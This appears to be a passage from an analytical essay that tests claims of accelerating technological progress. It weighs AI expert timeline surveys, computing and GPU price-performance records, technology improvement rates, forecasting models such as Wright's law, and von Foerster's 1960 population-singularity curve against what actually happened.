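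Repeating the survey also tests whether the rate is constant, because if it is, the predicted date shouldn't move. The 2016 answers implied 40 years from then, which would have left 33 in 2023. When Grace and colleagues repeated the calculation that year, the median was 19. The formula in their appendix doesn't subtract the years each person had already worked, and if the published median doesn't either, the time left was even shorter. If both groups measured the distance in the same way, the rate would have had to double about every ten years to turn 40 into 19.

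That matches Kurzweil's figure but only weakly supports him. Different people answered, and because they had typically spent only five years in their area, the 2023 result mostly reflects progress since about 2018, so it is sensitive to a short burst. Grace and colleagues also caution that no particular share of subfields has to reach human level before AI as a whole does.

Researchers have moved their direct forecasts earlier too. AI Impacts asks them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives the new date as 2042, which means the expected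 wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

Researchers gave those answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before AI Impacts published them. Only 10% of the people it invited responded, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. Selection can also skew a survey in the other direction, because expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

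Wording makes an even larger difference. When the 2024 survey asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2098, 56 years later. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability expected human-level AI in 17 years, while people who named a probability for a given year gave answers that implied 34. If forecasts double with the phrasing, researchers probably don't have a firm view about whether progress is accelerating.

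Narrower predictions are easier to check. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys on 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. The 2016 panel did well, with median dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one result outside its 90% confidence range. The 2022 panel predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones AI had reached when Alexander graded it, and eight of the nine fell outside its 90% range.

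The nine-to-nothing score is weaker evidence against the panel's forecasts than it seems. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date the 2022 panel gave for any milestone was 2024, so any milestone AI had already reached counted as early and none could yet count as late. The confidence ranges are better evidence, because they should have allowed for early arrivals. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey are also better evidence, because the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

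The 2016 panel also made some longer forecasts that now look decades too late. It expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051 and to prove publishable theorems in 2066. Grace and colleagues note that the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar bias in a more recent group, a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts that it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Hanson's contacts and the larger panels have therefore mostly underestimated progress since about 2022, at least on language and mathematics tasks.

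### Why a forecast that was too slow doesn't prove that progress compounds

Suppose a forecaster expects a goal to take 40 years at a constant rate of progress, but it takes 20. The rate may have doubled about every 11 years. It may instead have doubled once, at the start, when companies began spending far more, and then stayed level. Or the rate may never have changed, and the goal was only half as far away as the forecaster thought.

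All three explanations fit the miss equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the next goal needs another 40 years of work at the original rate. It will take between eight and nine years if the rate keeps doubling every 11 years, 20 years if the rate doubled once and then stayed constant, and 40 years if the rate never changed. A forecaster who responds to the first miss by adding compound growth chooses the most aggressive of the three explanations without evidence for it.

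Forecasts can also be too late for reasons that have little to do with the technology. AI had already reached three of the nine milestones in Alexander's list before the 2022 survey began, including winning at poker in 2019. Someone who doesn't know what AI can already do will give dates that are too late even if progress is steady. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, no matter when they are asked. He found that the typical milestone date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, about halfway between no change and the six-year shift this habit would produce.

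The revisions to the main forecast don't look much like a response to steady acceleration either. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, while the dates for many individual tasks moved later. The main date then moved by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then by five years. Respondents could have been catching up with a trend they had been ignoring, or reacting to one striking product.

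If progress were compounding, its rate would keep rising over several periods when measured in the same unit. Surveys of changing groups of people can't show this very well, but more direct evidence has started to appear. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't fully check this conclusion.

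## Computing, storage and communications since the nineteenth century

Computing offers the strongest historical evidence that progress can speed up, because researchers can compare machines in similar units across more than a century. This evidence comes from broad measures, such as calculations per second per dollar, and from machines much older than the chip. Moore's law is a poor example of acceleration. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

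### A test of constant growth on six series

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tests whether information technology has improved exponentially. It uses a database, published by Koh and Magee in 2006, that covers storage (from punch cards to optical disks), transmission (from single cables to optical ones) and calculation (from mechanical calculators to supercomputers). Each of these three has one series for performance and one for performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Five of the six series start in the 19th century.

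These series use only record-breaking points, so missing data on ordinary machines has little effect. The results describe the best technology of each period, which may differ from what most people used.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant doubling time. Nagy and colleagues found that the points curved away from those lines, and that errors close together in time tended to resemble each other. They allowed for the related errors and fitted a more flexible curve:

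y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance in year t, α and β set its level and pace, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches 0, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when λ is negative. With a negative λ, the doubling time falls by 0.693|λ| years every year. If λ is −0.1, for example, it shortens by about 25 days a year. The doubling time reaches zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when the curve has a finite-time singularity. This is the growth law X′ = gX^φ from the first section, with φ equal to 1 − λ.

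In all six series, λ was negative and its 95% confidence interval excluded 0, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant doubling time. The result is convincing for the period as a whole, but the six series are not fully independent, because the performance and price series for each function draw on the same succession of technologies.

Each negative λ also implies a singularity date, but the standard errors are so large that Nagy and colleagues don't think any of the dates is meaningful. They doubt that the trends can last. Performance can't become infinite, so growth has to fall below the curve before the singularity date, and physical limits or costs may end the trend sooner. They mention that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. The research effort behind each improvement was rising too. They also warn that a curve fitted to past data may predict badly.

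In a companion piece, *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) criticize Kurzweil for dismissing curves of this kind. Kurzweil had derived some himself but rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite universe. Like Sandberg, Nagy and colleagues don't think an infinity discredits a curve. They take it to mean that the fit that supports past acceleration also predicts its end.

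They also offer a theoretical reason for the curve. If an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives when the last is finished, its arrival date tends to follow one of three standard statistical distributions. With a further assumption about costs, these lead to the formula above. But the three distributions correspond to a negative, zero and positive λ, so the theory would have fitted slowing progress just as well and doesn't give an independent reason to expect acceleration.

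### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

A series that grew at one steady rate and then at a faster steady rate would also fail a test of constant growth. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted two connected straight lines to the logarithm of each series, estimating the year of the break from the data. They also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential. They compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The two-line version scored better than the smooth λ curve on five of the six series, all except raw bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the λ curve on four. All the differences were too small to decide between the curves.

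If progress comes in steady stretches separated by jumps, a forecaster should extend the current rate and allow for another jump of unknown size at an unknown date, instead of shortening the doubling time every year. Nagy and colleagues distrust the two-line version for forecasting because a trend that has broken once may break again. That objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that past progress was smooth.

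In *What Next?*, the text of his Turing Award lecture, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) divided the record into three steady stretches, each with its own technology: machines without transistors, then discrete electronics, then chips that each hold many transistors. He still thought progress seemed to be accelerating, and noted that people disagreed about whether it would continue.

The economist William Nordhaus found one large break in the trend, around World War II. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compared 253 devices with a person doing sums by hand and put the total gain at a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. An earlier version, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimated a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the war and growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

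The table converts these figures into doubling times and adds those implied by the smooth formula in Kurzweil's *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005).

| Source | Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computer power | Century before World War II | about 30 years |
| Nordhaus | Computer power | 1940–2001 | 1.6 years |
| Gray | Performance per dollar | 1890–1960 | 7 years |
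| Gray | Performance per dollar | 1955–1985 | 2.3 years |
| Gray | Performance per dollar | 1985–1999 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil's formula | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 1900 | 4.1 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 1950 | 2.2 years |
| Kurzweil's formula | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 2000 | 1.2 years |

The estimates roughly agree about the late 20th century but differ about sevenfold on the years before the Second World War, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the oldest and least certain data. Nearly all commercial machines before the war could only add, so Nordhaus measured them by addition time. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as one without, which suggests the early gains were modest for someone who could already do sums on paper.

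Nordhaus's series switches from addition time to broader measures around 1944, close to the break he reports. The switch could shift the level of the series, but it is hard to see how it could produce six decades of 55% growth, so the wartime break is probably real. The investor Steve Jurvetson disagrees, arguing in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that successive S-curves in computing add up to a pure exponential, which the Depression and the World Wars didn't meaningfully disturb. He also warned Nagy and colleagues that people can tell any story they like by choosing where to cut a series, so Nagy and colleagues used a statistical procedure to choose the cut.

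A long-run average can hide a sharp change in the growth rate. The 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing* gives average growth of 30–35% a year since 1900, or a doubling about every two and a half years. Nordhaus's figures show growth far below that rate before the Second World War and far above it afterward.

Part of the last speed-up in Gray's account came from software, which he said improved 40% a year while hardware improved 60%. Hardware alone would have doubled about every 18 months, which isn't much faster than the rate Nordhaus gives for the period since 1940.

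A smooth curve fitted to Gray's figures soon reaches a singularity. His doubling times, each placed at the middle of its period, are 7 years in 1925, 2.3 years in 1970 and 1 year in 1992. A straight line through the first and last points reaches zero in about 2003, and a line through the last two reaches zero in about 2009. Between 1925 and 1992 there were roughly 24 doublings, so each took about 8% less time than the one before, on average. That is close to the 10% cut per doubling in the AI 2027 curve. Defenders of that curve can therefore cite a real technology that sped up about as much for most of a century. But the two big changes in Gray's record came with new kinds of machine, and computing passed both dates without a singularity.

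### What Tuomi and Kurzweil meant by "exponential"

In 2002 and 2003, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticized claims of exponential growth in computing, and Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi had denied that computers improved much. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, two computers Kurzweil had used "never really existed": a machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second, and one he had recently bought for $2,000 that ran a billion per second. He also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

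Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) say in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that Tuomi had not claimed this. They think Tuomi used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used the word very loosely.

Kurzweil's example of two machines can't show whether the doubling time stayed constant, shrank or grew. If "several million" was three million, performance per dollar rose about six-million-fold between the two machines. That is 22 or 23 doublings in some 36 years, but it gives only an average doubling time. Detecting a change requires data on many machines in between. When Nagy and colleagues looked at many machines, they also found that growth had not been strictly exponential. Their result supports Kurzweil's argument that the growth rate itself was rising.

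### Where growth slowed after 2000

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, is the clearest case of a trend that stopped. It rose from about 5 million in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, doubling roughly every two years. It then levelled off at around 3.5 billion because faster chips gave off more heat than manufacturers could affordably remove. Kurzweil's 2005 book used a 2002 industry forecast to project that clock speed would rise until 2016, but Muehlhauser and Rieber note that actual speeds fell far short.

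Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. That kept the number of transistors growing, but a program only runs faster on such a chip if programmers can split its work into parts that run at the same time. A forecaster tracking clock speed would have seen progress stop in about 2004, while one counting transistors would have seen growth continue as before.

Muehlhauser and Rieber give several other examples of slowing:

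- The capacity of memory chips (DRAM) quadrupled every three years for two decades, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once.
- The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after that.
- The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and were still comparatively flat in 2014.

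Growth in computations per dollar held up better. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series with newer processors and found it was still growing exponentially. They didn't test whether the doubling time was still shrinking, but they described a steady trend and warned that it might soon slow.

However, some evidence suggests that the end of clock-speed gains didn't immediately slow every measure of value for money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that Intel processor prices fell 42% a year between 2004 and 2013. If that figure already accounts for better performance, as such price indexes usually do, computing per dollar doubled about every 15 months.

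The slowdown is much clearer by 2021. In *Trends in Computing*, Blok (2011) recorded the prices of parts for PCs costing under $2,000 from local Canadian advertisements, and updated the figures until January 2021. By then memory per dollar was doubling every 53 months and internet bandwidth per dollar every 56 months. The speed per dollar of a motherboard with its processor was essentially flat, with an estimated doubling time of 130 years and an uncertainty over three times as large. Hard-disk capacity per dollar was falling fast enough to halve in about seven years.

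These are short-term estimates because Blok's method gives most weight to roughly the last 18 months. January 2021 also fell during a pandemic that disrupted supply. Local prices can change for reasons unrelated to engineering. For example, memory per dollar hardly changed before November 1995 and then rose sharply, which Blok attributes to the end of a monopoly. But in 2025 he said the trends had already slowed dramatically by 2021, and it is hard to explain a simultaneous slowdown in several parts by one shop or one shortage.

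Moore said in 2003 that doubling times would get longer. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, proposes a revised law in which growth stays high but gradually slows, and cautiously bets that it will hold for another 20 years. For ordinary computer parts, this revised law fits the record since 2011 better than any of the accelerating curves.

### The price-performance of AI chips

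AI chips are the best remaining candidate for continued acceleration, since companies now spend heavily on them. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 102 of Nvidia's datacenter graphics processors (GPUs) from 2007 to 2025. GPUs perform many calculations at once and do most of the world's AI computing. The table gives growth for the best chip of each year, with performance measured on 16-bit calculations. The performance-per-dollar row divides the paper's growth rate for performance by its growth rate for price.

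| Measure, best Nvidia chip each year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| Performance per dollar | about 37% | 2.2 years |
| Memory size per dollar | 5.8% | about 12 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | about 13 years |

Chip performance has grown very fast, but each new chip has also cost much more. Across all the datacenter chips, where prices rose more slowly, performance per dollar doubled about every two years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* cites a similar figure by Hobbhahn and colleagues for chips used in machine learning. Two years is about twice the doubling time Gray reported for 1985–1999.

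Doubling times for computing per dollar therefore did not keep shrinking after 2011, as far as these records show. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted one constant rate to the whole period, so their figures can't rule out some acceleration within it. But they note that even raw performance, ignoring price, grew slightly more slowly than that of Intel's desktop processors had in the late 1990s.

Kurzweil's formula implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2025, and a 300,000-fold gain in computing per dollar between 2007 and 2025. The actual gain for Nvidia's best chips was about 300-fold. Inflation and Nvidia's profit margins explain some of this thousandfold difference, but nowhere near all of it. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2023 for brain-level computing at $1,000 was also too early. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, exceeds 10¹⁶ calculations per second only with four-bit numbers, and it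 costs far more than $1,000.

The choice of number format can make progress appear to accelerate. Halving the number of bits used for each number usually doubles a chip's speed, but makes each calculation less precise. "Huang's law", a claim about Nvidia's progress named after its chief executive, is based on comparing older chips using 16-bit numbers with newer ones using as few as four bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues say this gives nearly double the rate of progress they find.

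Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, much of the gain came from a roughly tenfold jump in performance after Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and circuits designed for AI's matrix calculations in 2017. Without that jump, performance would have doubled about every 1.75 years instead of 1.3, and performance per dollar only about every 3.6 years. Kurzweil could fairly object to leaving it out, since his law relies on new designs of this kind. But these designs only restored roughly the pace of the late 1990s. Smaller number formats can't supply many more jumps, because a chip that already uses four-bit numbers can halve them only twice before it reaches a single bit.

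## Technologies outside computing

Computing power per dollar grew at a rising rate for most of a century, but few other technologies have done the same. Most have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year over the decades for which good data exist.

The broadest evidence comes from the engineer Christopher Magee's group at MIT. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) compared trends across many technologies, and the group's later papers give improvement rates for 28 of them. The group calls each technology a domain, meaning a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge.

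The researchers used 71 performance measures for the 28 domains. The measures don't depend on size, so a machine doesn't count as better just because it is bigger. For hybrid corn, which the group studied later, the measure was bushels per acre. The researchers kept only record-breaking results for the technology as a whole, ignoring the ups and downs of single products or companies. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance, and its slope is the yearly rate of improvement. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists all 28 rates. The table shows some of them, with the doubling time each implies.

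| Technology | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 years |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 10 years |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 7 years |
| Aircraft | 12.2% | 6 years |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 years |
| Processor chips | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| MRI scanners | 47.5% | 1.5 years |
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 years |

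The median is about 15% a year. Corn yields rose by only 1.2% to 2.4% a year, depending on the data source.

Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, call the rates "roughly time independent". This rules out very strong acceleration, because if Kurzweil's decade rule applied to percentage rates, a technology that improved 5% a year would improve 20% a year two decades later, and a straight line would fit its record badly. A slow speed-up is much harder to exclude. Two members of the same group had earlier fitted straight lines to six information-technology series that later turned out to curve.

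Technology as a whole could also accelerate while each technology improves at a constant rate. Suppose two technologies start with equal performance, and one improves 3% a year and the other 33%. Their average performance grows 18% a year at first. After ten years the faster one makes up nearly all of the total, so the average grows 32% a year, though neither technology has sped up. But the average can never grow faster than 33%, so this kind of acceleration fades out.

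New technologies could raise that ceiling. The slowest domains, such as electric motors and milling machines, date from the 19th century or earlier, while most of the fastest date from the 20th. But age can't fully explain the difference, because solar panels and superconductors are also fairly recent and improve by less than 10% a year.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) explains the differences by how products work. In the model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially, and science keeps adding basic ideas to combine. A technology benefits slowly if its parts interact a lot, because changing one part causes problems in others. It benefits quickly if a small change in some dimension brings a large gain in performance. All the domains draw on the same stock of ideas, so they should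 all speed up together if that stock began to grow faster, but the 28 domains show no obvious sign of this.

### Estimating rates from patents

Technologies with good performance data account for less than 15% of American patents, so the group looked for a way to estimate how fast the rest improve. It found each domain's patents by selecting those that examiners had put in both a relevant international class and a relevant American one. It then looked for patent features that correlate with fast improvement.

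The number of patents in a domain is a poor guide to its improvement rate, with a correlation of only 0.38 (Benson and Magee 2016, *Correction*). Citations are a better guide. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee 2015) reports a correlation of 0.76 for a measure that combines the importance of a domain's patents with how quickly other patents cite them. This measure accounts for about 58% of the variation in improvement rates between domains.

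Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used a newer measure, how central a domain's patents are in the citation network, to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 domains that contain 97% of American patents. The slowest is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9% a year, and the fastest is network management for client-server software, at 228.8%. More than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank.

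The highest figures may be unreliable. Most of the fastest domains are software, where people have rarely measured performance over long periods, and 228.8% is more than three times the highest rate among the 28 measured domains. Patents can also change for reasons unrelated to progress. For corn, the method gave the right rate only with patents filed before 2008, when companies' patenting practices began to change. The survey is good evidence that most technologies improve slowly, but it gives each domain a single rate, so it can't show whether any of them sped up.

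### Lucky runs that look like acceleration

Even a technology with a constant average rate has good and bad years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is log cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year a forecaster should start from the new, lower cost but still expect an average change of μ each year.

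Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. For each possible past date, they estimated μ from the previous six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, and grew about as the model predicts once they allowed for the tendency of years of fast improvement to follow one another.

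In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. With m at 5 and τ at 20, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from estimating the rate from only five yearly changes. Raising m to 16 reduces the second term to 25.

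Longer histories improved the forecasts, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. This is useful evidence against acceleration, because if rates of improvement had been rising quickly, older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond 11 years, where there are fewer data, progress was if anything slightly slower than the constant-rate forecasts.

Chance alone can make progress in solar panels appear to accelerate. Their cost fell about 10% a year, but the yearly change typically strayed from that average by about 15 percentage points. Farmer and Lafond's figures imply that, even if the true rate never changed, the second of two successive five-year periods would look at least ten points a year faster than the first about one time in five. An observer could easily see 5% a year followed by 15% and conclude that the rate of progress had tripled.

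The problem is worst for the technologies that attract the most excitement, because faster improvement tends to come with larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing has fallen fastest in the set, and its typical shock is about as large as its average yearly improvement.

This evidence means that five good years are very weak grounds for shortening a forecast, but it doesn't rule out the kind of slow acceleration found in computing. Most of the series have only 15 or 20 data points, and Farmer and Lafond themselves suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for 50 years or so.

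### Whether faster production brings faster progress

Wright's law is a better basis for adjusting a forecast for acceleration than a recent run of good years. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on the total number of units ever made. Under his law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is that total and w is a constant for each technology, so every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost proportional to e^(−mt), where t is time and m is the yearly rate of decline.

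In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four others by using earlier data to predict the known later costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

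The two laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law, with w = m/g. The laws differ only when production growth changes. Solar panel production was doubling about every three years while costs fell about 10% a year, so each doubling cut the cost by roughly a quarter. If production began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict that costs fall about 14% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

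Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to decide between the laws. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better. The Second World War is more informative, because governments suddenly ordered huge numbers of weapons. Singh and colleagues cite a study which found that production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the falling costs of military products in those years.

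So a forecaster who expects production to grow faster has a reason to expect faster progress, and can derive the size of the adjustment from w instead of guessing it. If the wartime split holds elsewhere, though, the speed-up would be only about half as large as Wright's law implies. By the same reasoning, progress should slow once the market fills and production grows more slowly.

### Small arms since 1200

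The longest reported case of acceleration outside computing is in infantry weapons. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) assembles data on more than 120 weapons, from medieval longbows to modern assault rifles, and finds faster-than-exponential improvement over about 800 years.

There is no standard measure of how good such a weapon is, and no single property rises smoothly. Kott and colleagues therefore built a composite from muzzle velocity V, effective range D, projectile mass M and rate of fire R:

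F = constant × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

They chose these exponents to make F follow a smooth curve over time as closely as possible, rather than basing them on what soldiers need. They fixed only the scale, by giving V an exponent of 2, as in kinetic energy. Some of the regularity therefore comes from the method. They call F a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance.

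On the preferred curve, the logarithm of F, the composite measure of small-arms quality, rises with the square of the number of years since 1200. The doubling time for quality was about 61 years in 1500, 30 years in 1800 and 23 years in 2000. This acceleration is real but very gentle. After eight centuries, F was growing about 3% a year, roughly as fast as electric motors were improving. The curve never reaches infinity, and its percentage growth rate would not double again until 2800.

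A curve with two constant rates and a break in 1832 fits the weapons data slightly better on two of the three scores that Kott and colleagues used. Rifles changed radically around then, with the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse needle gun. The researchers preferred the smooth curve partly because it did better in simulated forecasts from 1800 or 1900. But nobody in 1800 could have known about a break in 1832, so that test put the two-rate curve at a disadvantage. As with computing, a single jump in the rate of progress fits the record at least as well as continuous acceleration.

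Kott and colleagues extend their curve to 2050, when F would be about six times as high as for the best current weapon. They then add up plausible improvements, mostly longer range from computer-aided aiming, and arrive at nearly the same figure. They had to assume the size of each improvement, so the match does little to confirm the extrapolation.

### Travel speed

Travel speed is an example of fast progress that stopped. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 50 km/h in 1903. The DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 970. Between the two airliners, cruising speed doubled about every 14 years. Someone who extended that trend from 1958 at a constant percentage rate, with no adjustment for acceleration, would have expected airliners to fly at about 27,000 km/h by 2026, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

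Airliners today fly no faster than the 707 did. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,150 km/h from 1976, but airlines retired it in 2003 and nothing has replaced it. The official speed record for a jet aircraft, about 3,530 km/h, also dates from 1976. Engineers could have built more supersonic airliners, but passengers would not pay enough to make them profitable. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns far more fuel, and governments restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise.

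Aircraft still improved in other ways. The MIT group's figure for aircraft, 12.2% a year, is more than twice the rate at which speed grew even in the best years, so the group's measure must include something besides speed. A forecaster in 1970 could have predicted the rate of improvement in aircraft correctly and still been completely wrong about journey times.

Such plateaus are common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers 11 series, with 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, and many plateaus lasted decades. These examples show that a technology can stall after two decades of steady progress. They don't show how often a typical technology stalls, because AI Impacts identified the periods and plateaus by eye and chose series that illustrate stalled progress.

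### Whether people adopt inventions faster

Kurzweil also inferred acceleration from how much faster the mobile phone spread than the telephone. Benson and Magee quote a similar claim from 1995, that technological change and diffusion had both sped up significantly in recent years.

Kurzweil's figure of seven years for the mobile phone to reach a quarter of Americans depends on when the count begins. The first commercial mobile network in the United States opened in 1983, and subscriptions took until about 1998, or 15 years, to reach a quarter of the population. The mobile phone also had an easier start than the landline telephone, because mobile companies could connect their customers to an existing telephone system, while the earlier companies had to run a wire to every home.

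In other pairs of inventions, the later one spread more slowly. Television went from about 9% of American households in 1950 to 87% in 1960. The home computer was in about 8% of households in 1984 and did not reach half until 2000.

In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the time between an invention and its first use in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies, which supports the claim that inventions now reach countries sooner. Some of the decline could be an illusion, because the slowest countries may not have adopted the newest inventions yet, which would leave their long lags out of the average.

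Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri separates when a technology arrives in a country from how heavily people use it afterwards. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Faster arrival therefore doesn't mean faster spread, and neither means faster improvement, since a product can reach everyone within a few years and then hardly get better.

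### Technologies that drop out of the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no clear fall. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which generally became more expensive. Leaving them out made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but it gave the forecasts an advantage no real forecaster has, since nobody at the time could know which technologies would get cheaper. For example, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

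The MIT group's method can hide a slowdown in another way, because a technology that stops setting records adds no new data points. A line through the record speeds of airliners rises steadily from the DC-3 to Concorde, and the half-century since does not change that line unless the analyst includes the years without a record.

The sample may also understate acceleration, because Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excludes technologies that have only just taken off. But a technology that speeds up soon attracts manufacturers, researchers and record-keepers, while one that stalls tends to lose them. The available data therefore probably omit more slowdowns than speed-ups, and they still mostly show constant rates.

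## World population and economic output

Most individual technologies have improved at a roughly constant rate, but world population and economic output grew at rising rates for thousands of years. Some curves that researchers have fitted to this history reach infinity in the 21st century. The best known does so in 2026, which makes it easy to check.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the late 1950s and fitted this formula:

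N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is population and t is the year. On this curve, population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87 (Friday 13 November 2026), give or take five and a half years. Each doubling takes about half the time left before that date.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might be different, because they communicate and can work together against nature, so a larger population could grow faster. Their curve typically differed from historical population estimates by only about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But they chose the formula after seeing all the data, so these results are much weaker evidence than a real forecast would be.

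The table compares the formula's predictions with what happened next. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
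| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

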